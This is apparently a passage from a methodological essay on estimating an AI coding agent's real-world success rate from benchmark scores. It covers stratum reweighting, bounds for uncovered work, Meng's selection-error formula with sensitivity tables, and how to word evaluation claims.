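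*RealClawBench* gives such distances from a later set of 11,638 sessions, none of which became a task. The distance is 0.263 for its own tasks and 0.823 for SWE-bench's. If an agent's success rates in different categories were all within 50 points of each other, reweighting the categories to match the later sessions would change its RealClawBench score by at most 13 points. Because the benchmark deliberately includes extra tasks from rare categories, it defines both a plain success rate for the released tasks and a rate weighted by each category's share of real sessions.

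Reweighting assumes that the agent's average success rate within each stratum is the same on the suite as on the workload. Suppose the suite's bug fixes are mostly small and clearly described, and the agent would solve only 50% of the company's bugs. Its true accuracy on the workload is then 0.40 × 50% + 0.60 × 30% = 38%, so the reweighted estimate of 46% is 8 points too high.

Reweighting can make an estimate worse. If the suite's makers picked unusually hard features, and the agent would solve 60% of the company's features, its true accuracy on the company's tasks is 0.40 × 70% + 0.60 × 60% = 64%. The original score of 62% was nearly right by luck, and reweighting lowered it to 46% by tripling the weight of the unusually hard features.

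Finer strata can help. For example, an evaluator could separate small fixes from large ones, since the agents in earlier comparisons solved far more of the small ones. But each extra feature splits the suite into smaller groups. Shi and colleagues describe requests with 171 categories along six dimensions but have only 129 tasks, so most combinations of categories must be empty. Matching each dimension separately is easier, but it has the same weakness as the seven matched averages in the Italian census sample. The best check is to run the agent on a few randomly chosen tickets from the company's log and compare its success rate in each stratum with the rate in the suite.

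### Bounds for work that no task covers

Weighting the tasks cannot correct for kinds of work that the suite leaves out. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) compares SWE-Bench Pro with 4,782 sessions of software engineers working in JetBrains's programming tools. New features and bug fixes make up 93.8% of the benchmark's tasks but well under half of the engineers' messages. In the rest, they asked agents to explain code, answer questions, plan, review, reorganize code or run things. The coverage study by Wang and colleagues found similar gaps between benchmarks and whole occupations.

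An evaluator can still calculate the range of accuracies that the results allow. Suppose the reweighted 46% applies to three quarters of a workload, and no task in the suite resembles the remaining quarter. The agent's overall accuracy is 0.75 × 46% = 34.5% if it would fail all the uncovered work, and 34.5% + 25% = 59.5% if it would solve all of it. The range is as wide as the uncovered share, however many tasks or runs the suite has. For the engineers' messages, a score on features and bug fixes alone would leave a range of more than 50 points.

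These bounds treat the 46% as exact. Multiplying its standard error of 6.5 points by 0.75 gives 4.9 points, and extending both bounds by 1.96 times that gives a range of 25% to 69%.

An evaluator who knows something about the uncovered work can narrow the range. If the evaluator is sure the agent would solve between 20% and 60% of it, the bounds for the whole workload become 39.5% and 49.5%. Collecting some data is usually better. If the evaluator draws 20 tasks at random from the uncovered quarter and the agent solves ten, the estimate for the whole workload is 47%, with an interval of 36% to 58%, half as wide as before. Twenty tasks are a small sample, but any error in the solve rate they give is multiplied by only 0.25 in the overall estimate, because the uncovered work is a quarter of the workload.

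The same calculation applies to the 22 sessions that Brueckner and colleagues dropped. A majority of the judges considered Claude Opus 5 fully successful on 75% of the 178 remaining requests. Over all 200 sampled requests, the figure could be from 67% to 78%, or roughly 60% to 84% after allowing for sampling error. The first range is only 11 points wide because they dropped only 11% of their sample. A suite that discards 95% of its candidates would have a range of 95 points.

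Bounds are less useful for comparing two agents, because either could be better on the work the benchmark doesn't cover. If agent B leads by 4 points on three quarters of the workload, its overall lead could be anything from −22 to 28 points. A buyer would have to test both agents on the remaining quarter or have good reason to believe they perform similarly there.

### The error from selecting tasks

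The bounds range from the agent solving none of the uncovered work to solving all of it. In practice, benchmark makers may only slightly favour tasks that an agent can solve. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) gives an exact formula for the error this preference causes.

Suppose a suite contains n of the N tasks in a population, so the sampling fraction is f = n/N. Let y be the agent's success probability on a task, and let R be 1 for tasks in the suite and 0 for all others. The average of R over the whole population is f. The average of R × y is the total of y over the suite's tasks, divided by N, so dividing it by f gives the fixed-suite accuracy. Subtracting the population accuracy gives the error:

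error = average(R × y)/f − average(y) = [average(R × y) − f × average(y)]/f.

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of R and y. A covariance equals the correlation, ρ, times the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of y is σ, and that of R is √[f(1 − f)], because R is 1 for a fraction f of the tasks and 0 for the rest. Dividing by f leaves

error = ρ × √[(1 − f)/f] × σ.

This is an algebraic identity, so it holds however the makers chose the tasks. It gives only the error due to task selection, and chance variation between runs adds further error.

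For example, a suite might contain 500 tasks from a population of a million, and an agent might always solve half of the population and never solve the other half. Then σ is 0.5, the sampling fraction is 0.0005, and the square root in the formula is 44.7. With a correlation of 0.005, the error is 0.005 × 44.7 × 0.5, or 11 points. A random sample of 500 tasks would have a standard error of 2.2 points. An error of 11 points would be typical of a random sample of only 20 tasks.

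A correlation of 0.005 is large for a suite that contains only 500 of the million tasks. Under random sampling, the correlation would typically be about 0.001 in size. Even if the makers had picked only tasks that the agent can solve, it would have been 0.022. An error of 11 points means that the agent solves about 306 of the 500 tasks instead of 250, so tasks it can solve were about 1.6 times as likely to enter the suite as those it cannot.

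Meng stresses that a larger sample may not help. Data from the 2016 US presidential election suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between voting for Donald Trump and reporting it in a survey. With that correlation, a survey of 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would typically be as far off as a random sample of about 400. Yet the usual formula would give the larger survey a tiny margin of error.

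If the correlation stays the same, the error relative to the standard error grows with the square root of the population size. Meng calls this the law of large populations. But if makers always favour solvable tasks by 1.6 to 1, the correlation shrinks as the population grows and the error stays at about 11 points, so defining a suite's population more broadly doesn't necessarily make the suite less accurate. A correlation from one population therefore can't simply be reused for another of a different size.

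### Using the formula when the correlation is unknown

The correlation between R and y is unknown. Every task in the suite has R = 1, so the agent's results on the suite contain no direct information about it. Meng accepts this limit, because anyone who could estimate the correlation from the sample alone could calculate the error and remove it. Pollsters can calculate the correlation after an election, when they know the true result. An evaluator would need results from a random sample of the population, and could then use those results to estimate the population score directly.

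Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, raise further objections based on a US survey about COVID-19 that they helped to run, which received around 250,000 responses a week. Other researchers had used Meng's formula to argue that the survey's estimate of the national vaccination rate was no more accurate than one from a random sample of 20 people. Reinhart and Tibshirani agree that the survey overestimated vaccination, but they had designed it to track changes and compare places. A random sample would have needed almost 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as the survey did on 27 March 2021.

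Benchmarks have a similar advantage when they rank agents. If benchmark makers favour easy tasks, the scores of two agents, A and B, may both be too high while the difference between them is about right. The formula also applies to this difference if y is B's success probability minus A's. The correlation is then between selection and B's advantage over A, and it may be close to zero even when the correlation for each agent's score is not. But selecting tasks that one agent failed favours the other, so the correlation is not always close to zero.

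Reinhart and Tibshirani also point out that the formula assumes correct measurements. People may misreport whether they were vaccinated, and a benchmark's tests may pass a faulty repair. The formula covers only the error from selecting tasks, so an evaluator has to assess the scoring separately.

Even with these limits, the formula is useful for sensitivity analysis, in which an evaluator tries several plausible degrees of selection and sees whether the conclusion changes. The ratio between the chances of selecting solvable and unsolvable tasks is easier to judge than the correlation. For a suite with a score of s and a ratio of k, population accuracy is

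s/[s + k(1 − s)].

The table applies this to a score of 50% on 500 tasks from a population of a million, again assuming that the agent solves each task either every time or never.

| How many times likelier a solvable task was to enter | Correlation | Population accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.25 | 0.0025 | 44% |
| 1.5 | 0.0046 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.0079 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.013 | 25% |

A buyer who needs an agent to solve at least 40% of its tasks can ask whether the benchmark's makers might have favoured solvable tasks by more than 1.5 to 1. That seems quite possible if they kept only tasks that an earlier agent had completed, and less likely if they chose tasks without looking at any agent's results and lost few of them to technical problems. The table shows how strong the selection would have to be to change the buyer's decision, but not whether it was that strong.

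### How to word the claim

A score should come with a statement of what it applies to. For the suite of 100 tasks, a claim about exactly those tasks could read:

> Agent A succeeded in 50% of runs on the 100 tasks in version 1 of this suite, with five runs per task. The 95% interval for its average success probability on these tasks is 48% to 52%. We chose the tasks by hand, and the result applies only to them.

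Lago and colleagues word their own restriction similarly. The report should also give the model, harness, settings and scoring rule, and list any tasks the makers removed or repaired.

A claim about a sampled population needs a description of the sample and its losses. In the earlier ticket example, the evaluator drew 130 tickets to get 100 usable ones. If the agent attempts each of these once and solves 50, the claim could read:

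> We drew 130 of the 8,000 tickets in last year's log at random and could turn 100 of them into tasks. The agent solved 50 of those in one run each. The 95% interval for its success rate is 40% to 60% on tickets that we could turn into tasks. For all tickets in the log, it is 30% to 70%, because we do not know how the agent would have done on the other 30.

Evaluators should report what is missing from the log, the inclusion probability for each stratum and the reasons for discarding tickets. They should also report whether they calculated the interval by resampling single tickets or groups of related ones.

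A claim about next year's tickets, or about work that nobody sampled, rests on assumed similarity. So does any claim from *ShellBench* about real requests, because Koc and colleagues had developers write its tasks. For the company with the reweighted suite, the claim could read:

> The agent solved 70% of the suite's bug fixes and 30% of its features. Our work is 40% bug fixes and 60% features. If the agent does as well on our tasks of each type as on the suite's, we expect it to solve 46%, with a 95% interval of 33% to 59%. However, the suite's tasks weren't drawn from our work. If, within each type, tasks the agent can solve were 1.5 times as likely to enter the suite as the ones it can't, the estimate falls to 38%, and if the reverse is true, it rises to 55%.

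The report should explain why the company thinks its tasks are similar to the suite's, where it got its figures for the mix of work, and whether the agent's developers could have trained it on the suite. If a quarter of the company's work had no counterpart in the suite, the claim should also include the range of 25% to 69% for the whole workload.
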